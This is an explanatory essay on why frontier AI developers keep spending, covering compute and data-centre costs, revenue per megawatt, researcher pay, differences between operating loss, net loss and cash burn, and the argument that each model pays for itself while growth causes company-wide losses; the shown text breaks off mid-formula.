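# Why frontier AI developers keep spending: compute, data centres and the replacement of models

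## What frontier AI developers are and how they earn and spend

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their largest cost is usually compute, the computing capacity they use to develop and run their models, which comes mostly from AI chips in data centres. Fast-growing sales have not reliably brought them profits. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% on the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

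### The developers and their customers

The research institute Epoch AI names five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceX's xAI. OpenAI may have had a narrow lead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The figure for Google DeepMind could be anywhere between 1 million and 2.5 million. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. China's six leading AI firms together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

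Developers charge for their models in several ways. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a limited amount of use; Anthropic's individual plans run from $20 to $200 a month. A business that builds a model into its own software usually pays by the token, which is a word or part of one. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens sent to its Opus 5.5 model and $20 per million tokens the model produces. If the model reads 500,000 tokens of code and writes 50,000 for a programming task, the task costs $3. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions brought in 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies.

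When customers use the models more, usage fees rise along with the cost of serving them, but a subscriber who stays within the allowance pays the same fee and costs more to serve. Free users bring in no revenue directly, which matters a good deal to OpenAI because ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in the free version and in Go, a cheap subscription. Sacra notes that Anthropic has promised to keep advertisements out of Claude.

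### Renting compute and owning it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on audited accounts made public by the press. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in it, buy its models and sell competing AI products, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic buys little equipment itself. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

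Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI sit inside companies that own data centres. Google also designs its own AI chips, which Sacra thinks can make its models cheaper to run. Owners also rent out capacity to their rivals. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029.

Ownership changes how the spending appears in the accounts. An owner pays for chips and buildings up front, which is capital expenditure, and then records the cost through depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the price over the asset's expected useful life. A renter records its fees as a running cost while it uses the capacity, though it may have committed to them years earlier. Ownership also makes the AI business harder to observe from outside. Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models, other AI applications and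 cloud customers, and Epoch AI could only estimate the shares. For that reason, most of the verifiable information about the finances of frontier models comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the compute does

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, the developer's software shows the model some text, has it predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The software repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then usually train the model further on tasks whose results can be checked, such as fixing code, and reinforce the behaviour that led to success.

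Before and during the main training run, researchers train smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods. Many of these experiments yield nothing useful, and customers never use most of the models, but training them takes the same kind of chips as training the finished model. Development spending covers research, experiments and the training of future models.

Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to answer users. The model produces its answer one token at a time and performs a new round of calculation for each. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with every answer.

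As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model processes. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, and serving *T* tokens to customers takes about 2*NT*. The two are equal when *T* = 3*D*, when the model has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it was trained on. A popular model can pass that point, but experiments and work on successors can still keep a developer's total spending on development above its spending on serving. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

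The same formula helps explain why better models have needed more compute. Developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, and doubling both *N* and *D* quadruples the compute needed for training. A model's prediction error has tended to fall by a similar proportion each time compute grows by a given multiple, so each further improvement has required a larger absolute increase in compute than the last. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, but developers have mostly used the savings to build more capable models. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which makes inference more expensive too. Anthropic told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", in a passage that Forlini quotes. This pattern in past models does not guarantee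 that the next increase in compute will produce an improvement that customers will pay for.

### An invented income statement

Suppose a developer sells one model at a time. In year 1 it sells Model A and develops Model B, and in year 2 it sells Model B and develops Model C. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 100 | 300 |
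| Cost of serving customers | 40 | 120 |
| Left after serving | 60 | 180 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 60% |
| Development spending | 90 | 240 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | 20 | 40 |
| Operating result | −50 | −100 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which is mainly inference compute. Here the developer keeps 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, so each additional answer it sells improves its operating result, which is what remains after all running costs, including development spending. In year 2 the developer sold three times as much at the same gross margin, but its operating loss doubled because the cost of developing the next model rose by 150 million, while the revenue left after serving customers rose by only 120 million.

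A company that loses money on each sale differs from one that loses money because it is expanding. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MoviePass, a subscription service that bought cinema tickets at full price for its members. In the first half of 2018 it took in $121 million and paid $313 million for tickets, a gross margin of minus 159%, and each new member who frequently went to the cinema added to its losses. Amazon also lost money for years, but its losses came from expansion. In 2001 it kept about 21 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of the goods. Lee compares healthy growth like Amazon's to a coffee shop chain whose older branches are profitable but whose owner opens new ones so quickly that the chain as a whole keeps reporting record losses.

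The comparison fits the invented developer up to a point. Model B cost 90 million to develop and brought in 180 million after serving costs, so it earned back its development cost plus another 90 million. Without Model C, the developer would have finished year 2 with an operating profit of 140 million. But an old model may lose most of its customers once a better one is available, while a coffee shop keeps its regulars when the owner opens another branch across town. Without Model C, the developer would have had only Model B to sell in year 3, and the statement doesn't show how much of the 300 million it would have earned again. A good part of the disagreement about these companies is over that question.

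Real accounts also do not separate costs as clearly as the table does. Anthropic publishes the ratio of its revenue to its total compute cost, but Sacra warns that this does not give a gross margin, because the cost includes compute that was not used to serve customers. Epoch AI divides AI companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

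### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

News reports use different measures of a developer's losses, and the figures for the same period can differ by tens of billions of dollars. An operating loss is the amount by which running costs exceed revenue. A net loss also includes items outside operations, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. Cash burn is the amount by which the cash a company spends exceeds the cash its business brings in.

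Convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, can create a large gap between the first two figures. Suppose an investor lends a young company $10 million on a note that converts into one million shares, each worth $10. A year later, the shares are worth $50 each, so the note converts into $50 million of shares. A company that carries the note at its current value has to record the additional $40 million as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the company hands over shares and the debt disappears. The existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the company.

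Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge on financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the first-half charge to the rising value of Anthropic's shares and adds that the notes had in effect already converted. Anthropic's operating loss over the nine months was $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, Sacra reports. Almost none of the $104 billion was therefore money spent. OpenAI's operating and net losses for 2025 also differed widely, at $20.9 billion and $60.4 billion respectively in the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cite.

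Cash and operating results also differ for more ordinary reasons. Some costs involve no payment, such as shares given to staff or the $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations that Anthropic recorded in the third quarter, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). For equipment, the payment comes before most of the expense. A company that buys $50 million of chips and expects them to last five years pays the $50 million at once but records only $10 million of expense each year, so its cash burn can exceed its operating loss by $40 million in the first year.

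Operating loss is the better measure of whether customers cover the cost of the business, while cash burn is the better measure of how long it can continue without new money. Investors have so far supplied a great deal of new money. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

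### The loop, and three explanations of it

Over several generations of models, the spending has followed a pattern of four steps.

1. **Build.** The developer secures compute, runs experiments and trains a model.
2. **Sell.** It offers the model to customers. The model's tenure begins, meaning the time during which it is the developer's leading product.
3. **Be overtaken.** A rival releases something better or cheaper, or the developer replaces the model itself. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases come out, according to Sacra. Prices come under pressure as well: reductions that arrived with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, Nolan reports.
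4. **Build again at higher cost.** The developer trains a successor with more compute than before.

In practice the steps overlap. A developer starts on the successor while the current model is still selling, which is why the invented statement sets the revenue of one model against the cost of the next. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid $433 million for compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone; OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. These figures include the cost of serving many more customers, so they overstate how fast the cost of developing a single new model has risen.

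Developers have repeated this cycle several times, but that does not show that they have to, and there are three main views of why they continue. On the growth view, each model earns back what it cost, and the losses arise because developers pay for a larger successor before the current model has finished earning. On the rivalry view, a developer that stopped would soon lose its customers to those that carried on, so each keeps spending whether or not its last model paid for itself. On the over-commitment view, developers have promised to pay suppliers more than customers will pay them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this danger in the contrast between Anthropic's fixed bills for compute and its customers' freedom to leave.

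## What computing capacity and staff cost

The burden of a developer's fixed bills depends on what compute costs and how much of that cost ends when the owner switches the chips off. Analysts usually price compute by the gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. A one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

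### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

A data centre is a building that houses power and cooling equipment and racks, which are cabinets that hold servers, network switches and storage. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate is for a hypothetical American site belonging to a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The site's servers are all Nvidia GB200 NVL72s, racks that each link 72 AI chips.

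To add the two figures together, Epoch AI turns the purchase price into a yearly charge. Depreciation alone would understate that charge, because the money tied up in the chips could have earned a return elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore multiplies the price by a capital recovery factor, which works like the yearly payment on a loan. For an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is

*r*(1 + *r*)^*n* / ((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1).

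At 8% over five years it comes to 0.25, so someone who borrowed $100 would pay back about $25 a year and $125 in all. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. Together with the published totals, those factors imply roughly this split, in billions of dollars:

| | Up front | Factor | Per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
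| Servers and networking | 24 | 0.24 | 5.8 | 68% |
| Building, power equipment, cooling, land | 14 | 0.13 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Operating costs | – | – | 0.9 | 11% |
| Total | 38 | – | 8.5 | 100% |

The total cost of ownership is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and servers make up 60% of it. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site with older servers, came to $10.8 million per megawatt.

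The annual cost depends more on the useful life of the chips than on any other assumption here. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion a year if it lasts seven.

### Which gigawatt an estimate refers to

In 2025, Epoch AI put the price at $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Most of the gap between $44 billion and $38 billion comes from where analysts measure the gigawatt, because only part of the electricity that enters a site reaches the AI chips.

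Epoch AI estimates the power overhead at three levels of a data centre at peak operation. A server uses 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside it, because it also contains ordinary processors and connections. All the IT equipment together, including the switches between servers, uses 1.14 times as much as the servers. The whole facility, with its cooling, lighting and electrical losses, uses 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The facility therefore uses 2.44 times as much power as the AI chips, so about 41% of its power reaches them.

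The $44 billion estimate is for a gigawatt of servers, while the $38 billion estimate is for a gigawatt of IT equipment, which includes only about 0.88 gigawatts of servers. Multiplying $38 billion by 1.14 to cover a full gigawatt of servers gives about $43 billion, close to the other estimate. The price is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

Other estimates cover a wider range. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had cited $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. The manufacturer Foxconn expects data centres using one of those, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion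 Per Gigawatt*.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that the newest chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). On those figures, the cost of a given amount of computing falls even as the cost of a gigawatt rises.

### Chips, memory and the equipment around them

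Bernstein's estimate is more useful for seeing where the up-front money goes. The dollar amounts below are Bernstein's percentages of its $35 billion total. Cooling and the three kinds of power equipment are the larger items within mechanical and electrical systems.

| Part | Purpose | Share | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI chips (GPUs) | Do the calculations for training and inference | 39% | 13.7 |
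| Networking | Links the chips so that they can work on one task | 13% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary processors | Manage the servers | 3% | 1.1 |
| Storage | Holds data and saved models | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | Supply power and remove heat | about a third | about 12 |
| – generators and turbines | Produce power on the site | 6% | 2.1 |
| – transformers | Bring the grid's voltage down | 5% | 1.8 |
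| – uninterruptible supplies | Bridge short power cuts | 4% | 1.4 |
| – cooling | Carries heat out of the building | 4% | 1.4 |

Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price of its chips as gross profit. Bernstein estimates that this profit makes up about 29% of the cost of a data centre, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, can avoid part of this expense, saving about 19% of the total cost by Bernstein's estimate.

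High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component inside the chip package. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes it as memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. A language model needs a lot of it because the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly while producing an answer, and the processor sits idle if the memory is too slow.

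Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The processor itself made up 13%, and the packaging that joins it to the memory 15%. These are estimates, and memory's share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if every component's cost were at the far end of its range. Chip designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value.

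Memory's 63% share of component cost is a small part of the total cost of a data centre. If Nvidia's chips are 39% of the total and its profit is 29%, only about 10% is left for making the chips, and 63% of that is about 6% of the total. Bernstein puts the memory makers' share lower, at 3–4%. Doubling memory prices would therefore add only about 3–6% to the cost of a site, if Nvidia passed on the increase without adding a margin. Patel does not expect this. He thinks each supplier will raise its prices once it sees how much developers earn from a megawatt.

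The building and its electrical equipment cost less than the computing hardware but take longer to obtain. American data centres cost about $8–12 million per megawatt to build, excluding computing hardware, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Large transformers cost roughly 80% more than they did five years ago, and manufacturers receive orders faster than they can fill them, the Indian investment platform Groww reports in *Everything that is built around the chips*.

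### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Data centres once used much the same air conditioning as offices, but a modern one gives off more than 50 times as much heat per square foot as an office, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*. Nvidia specifies an operating range of 5 to 30°C for one of its H100 systems. Running equipment outside its range shortens its life, and since the servers are the largest cost, saving money on cooling makes little sense.

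Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million per rack, including infrastructure, implies about 5,900 racks in a gigawatt, or around 170 kilowatts of site power for each. Cooling and losses add 40% to the rack's own use, which is therefore about 120 kilowatts. A rack is the size of a wardrobe and gives off as much heat as sixty household heaters.

Fans would have to push about 6.6 cubic metres of air through the rack every second to carry away 120 kilowatts of heat, if the air warmed by 15°C. Water can absorb about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so just under two litres a second would be enough. Liquid cooling runs pipes to metal plates that sit on the chips. Engineers pack the chips this tightly because shorter connections between them are faster, and moving the racks apart to let air through would lose some of that speed.

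Epoch AI uses an estimate that liquid cooling raises construction costs by 7–10%. Even if that applied to the full $14 billion in its model for the building, equipment and land, cooling would add at most $1.4 billion, which is small compared with the $24 billion of hardware it protects.

The heat is also increasing. Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware to fill about 3,557 racks, or about 280 kilowatts of site power per rack. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* advises operators to design power, cooling and computing equipment together, so a new generation of chips may also require changes to the building. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent upgrades, power and cooling among the reasons that AI data centres are expensive to own.

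### The electricity bill and the wait for power

Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial rates that gives more weight to states with more data centre projects. It also assumes that the IT equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, and that the facility as a whole uses 1.14 times as much as the IT equipment. This last ratio is the site's power usage effectiveness. It is lower than the 1.4 given above because it is an average over the year, while 1.4 describes the peak. A year has 8,760 hours, so the bill is

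1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 h × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million.

In Epoch AI's model, electricity makes up about two-thirds of the site's operating costs but only 7% of its total yearly cost. Bernstein's estimate of the electricity bill is more than twice as high, at $1.3 billion, because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a full gigawatt of use at every hour of the year. Using that estimate in Epoch AI's model would raise electricity's share of the yearly total to about 14%.

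The bill also depends on whether the chips train models or answer users' requests. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers used for training work at 80% of their capability on average, but that servers used for inference will work at only 20% in 2030 because demand from users varies. A site used mainly for inference may therefore use less electricity than Epoch AI assumes, although its chips cost just as much to own.

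Getting a data centre connected to the grid is a bigger problem than paying for its power. Data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024, and Smith and colleagues expect them to use 11.8% in 2030. Utilities and equipment makers have to expand to supply them, which takes time. At the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

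If the owner of the one-gigawatt site has installed all its servers but has to wait for power, the site still costs $7.6 billion a year, or about $630 million a month, excluding operating costs. A month's delay therefore costs more than a year's electricity. An owner who foresees the delay can order the servers later and leave only the building idle, which costs about $150 million a month. Four months of waiting then cost about as much as a year's electricity. Neither monthly figure includes the income the site would have earned.

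This explains why developers and their suppliers will pay more for power that comes sooner. If installing its own gas turbines saved a company a month's delay, and their power cost twice as much as grid power, the extra cost in the first year would be less than the cost of waiting. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that some people buy turbines only to resell them, because a turbine is worth far more to a data centre that cannot open without one.

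### Cost and revenue per megawatt

Developers that rent their compute pay more than Epoch AI's $8.5 million per megawatt, because the owner wants a profit. Patel puts the usual cost at $10–15 million per megawatt a year. Spot prices, for capacity rented at short notice, had risen more than 40% from their low in February 2026, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*.

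Capacity that is ready to use can cost much more. Patel says that SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million per megawatt a year. At the upper price, a gigawatt would bring in $40 billion a year, more than the $38 billion it costs to build in Epoch AI's model. Most owners can't charge that much, because lenders won't finance construction until a customer has signed. SpaceX and Meta can build first and find a customer later. Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt a year.

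Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt. In his example, $10 spent on inference capacity brings in $50 of revenue, leaving $40 that the developer can spend on training. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, calculates from the same figures that serving customers should leave a gross margin of 70–80%. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

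Anthropic's filed accounts roughly agree with Patel's ratio of five to one. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reported that less than a third of its compute spending went on serving customers, so revenue was at least $5.40 for each dollar spent on serving them.

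But the high figure applies only to the compute that serves customers. Across all of Anthropic's compute, including research and training, each dollar spent on compute brought in $1.82 of revenue. At a compute cost of $10–15 million per megawatt, revenue was roughly $18–27 million per megawatt. The developer has to cover staff and other costs from what is left after paying for compute, so it keeps a far smaller share of revenue as operating profit than one might expect from a gross margin of 70–80%.

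OpenAI's figures for 2025 look much worse. It took in $13.07 billion in revenue and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, so it earned 76 cents for each dollar it paid Microsoft. Zitron (2026) reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that payment as research and development and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. Patel says that OpenAI, too, now earns well over the cost of compute when it serves its latest models.

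Revenue per megawatt can also fall, because it depends on what customers will pay for a particular model. Patel expects it to stall if safety rules keep the best models off the market while competitors catch up.

Developers use more compute for research than for training any single model. Patel estimates that a developer uses about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the model it will sell and 40% for inference, though the inference share appears smaller in Anthropic's accounts. He also estimates that the main training run of Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. At $10–15 million per megawatt a year, the run would have cost at most $330–500 million. Anthropic spent more than that, about $690 million, on compute every two weeks in the first half of 2026.

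### What researchers cost

The people who design the experiments are the other large expense. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, or roughly $6 billion for a staff of about 4,000 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That was 46% of its revenue. The share was 14.6% at Alphabet, Google's parent, before it went public, and 5.9% at Meta (The Decoder, *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*). Salaries are extra, and they start above $200,000 for many jobs at OpenAI.

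Competition for a small group of researchers has pushed pay up. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, Meta offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion. That August, OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-off bonuses, some worth several million dollars.

The price of compute helps explain such offers. If a researcher finds a way to get 1% more out of a gigawatt that costs $8.5 billion a year, the improvement is worth $85 million a year, and more to a developer with several gigawatts. A rival that hires the researcher gains the same skill. The developer cannot know in advance who will make such a discovery, so it offers high pay to many people who might.

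Stock awards use no cash, so they suit a developer that needs its cash for compute, as long as employees expect the shares to hold their value. If the share price fell sharply, the developer would have to grant more shares or pay more in cash to keep the same people.

Even at these rates, developers spend more on compute than on people. Epoch AI compared Anthropic with two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

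| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| All compute | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic's figures are the least reliable, because Epoch AI pieced them together from press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections. Anthropic is also much larger, with expenses of $9.7 billion, compared with a little over $300 million for each of the others in the shorter periods shown. All three spent more than half of their money on compute, which suggests that the pattern comes from the nature of the business and not from Anthropic's size.

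Anthropic's filed figures suggest a lower compute share in 2026. In the first half of the year, its running costs (revenue plus operating loss) were about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up about 53%. Anthropic may define compute costs differently from Epoch AI, so the two percentages do not prove that the share fell.

### Which costs a developer can cut within months

A developer can change how it uses its compute much faster than it can change its compute bill. OpenAI withdrew its Sora video model in early 2026, partly to free capacity, and set daily limits for some subscribers. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to ration use during busy weekday hours and that Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand. These steps freed chips for other work but did not reduce the rent the companies paid for them.

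| Cost | What the developer can do within months | What it still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term rented compute | Let the contract end | Nothing after the end date |
| Long-term rented compute | Move it to other work, or find another user if the contract allows | Most or all of the rent |
| Its own data centres | Switch them off, or rent them out | About 89% of the yearly cost if they stand idle |
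| Advertising and other marketing | Cancel campaigns | Little |
| Salaries and bonuses | Stop hiring, dismiss staff | Severance pay |
| Stock awards | Grant fewer new ones | The expense of earlier awards as staff earn them |

The 89% follows from Epoch AI's model, in which operating costs are $0.9 billion of the $8.5 billion a year. The owner has already spent the rest or owes it to lenders. Renting out the site would recover some of the money, but if demand for AI fell everywhere, the rent would fall too.

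The costs that a developer can cut quickly are large. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to Zitron. Even if it had spent nothing on them and kept all its customers, its operating loss would still have been $15.2 billion.

Long-term compute is the largest cost that a developer cannot cut quickly. Anthropic's prospectus listed $518 billion of compute that the company largely cannot cancel, as Dina reported in *We must pay Google the difference* (2026). Some such contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. A developer that orders too little compute has to turn customers away for a time, but ordering too much may leave it owing more than it can earn. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would rather lose customers for a while than bankrupt the company by overestimating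 demand.

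## The view that each model pays for itself and growth causes the losses

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, have both defended the view that growth causes their companies' losses. "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," Amodei said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI made money on inference and would be very profitable if it did not pay for training, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). Both men raise money from investors, so they have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation. But the argument is mostly arithmetic, so anyone can work out which figures it depends on.

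### One set of accounts per model

Amodei gave the fullest version of this view in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He described a developer that trains a model for $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. During 2024 it also spends $1 billion training a successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025. That year it spends $10 billion on the next model. His figures are hypothetical and leave out every cost except training.

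| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | – | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The model the company trained in 2023 returned twice its cost, and so did the one it trained in 2024, yet viewed year by year the company seems to be in worsening trouble. Amodei compared the developer to someone who starts another, much larger company every year while the previous one is still paying out.

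The example only works if a model that costs ten times as much also brings in ten times the revenue. Amodei thinks this is realistic. He said that ten times the spending might raise a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart doctoral student, which a pharmaceutical company will often value about ten times as highly. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had climbed from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025.

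However, a record of profitable models is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the end of 2025, the developer in the example has spent $11.1 billion on training, 90% of it on a model that has not yet earned any revenue. If that model also earns twice its cost and the developer then stops, its total profit will be $11.1 billion. If the model earns nothing, the developer will have lost $8.9 billion, even though two of its three models were profitable. As long as each model costs ten times as much as the last, models with a proven return never account for more than a tenth of training spending.

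### When the losses stop

Suppose that the current model cost *C* to train last year and returns *m* times *C* this year, while the next model costs *g* times *C*. The result for the year is

*mC* − *gC* = (*m* − *g*)*C*.

In Amodei's example *m* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the developer loses 8*C*. That is $800 million when *C* is $100 million and $8 billion when *C* is $1 billion. The loss is four times the revenue in both years, so it grows only because the business does. Whenever *m* is greater than 1 and *g* is greater than *m*, each model makes money while the company loses money.

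In the example's next year, 2026, *C* is $10 billion, and revenue is $20 billion if the return holds. The developer's profit or loss that year then depends on how much it chooses to spend on the successor.

| Cost of the successor | *g* | Result for 2026 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 billion | 10 | −$80 billion |
| $30 billion | 3 | −$10 billion |
| $20 billion | 2 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 1 | +$10 billion |
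| Nothing | 0 | +$20 billion |

The developer can therefore make a profit while still training and releasing a new model every year, so long as each costs less than twice as much as the last. The change from loss to profit can be sudden, because the revenue from a large model arrives just as the developer stops increasing its spending.

Amodei expects *g* to fall because it cannot stay high forever. He told Dwarkesh Patel that compute was growing about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by only 10–20%. He expects that developers will eventually spend roughly the same on each new model as on the one before, and that the improvements will come from better methods.

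Altman described the same turning point for OpenAI in a podcast interview in December 2025. The interviewer had mentioned reports that OpenAI would lose about $120 billion before becoming profitable in 2028 or 2029. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* quotes Altman's reply that inference would take up a growing share of OpenAI's computing capacity until it "eventually subsumes the training expense". He added that OpenAI would be profitable "way, way earlier" if its training costs were not growing so fast.

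### The cost of serving customers

Amodei acknowledged on Cheeky Pint that inference also costs money, and asked his listeners to assume that the model would still make a profit. That is a big assumption, because at a gross margin of 50%, revenue of 2*C* leaves only *C* after serving costs, which is what the model cost to train. The model then breaks even, with nothing left for salaries, and the company makes a loss if the next model costs more than the last.

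If *h* is the gross margin, written as a fraction, the year's result before staff and other costs becomes

(*hm* − *g*)*C*.

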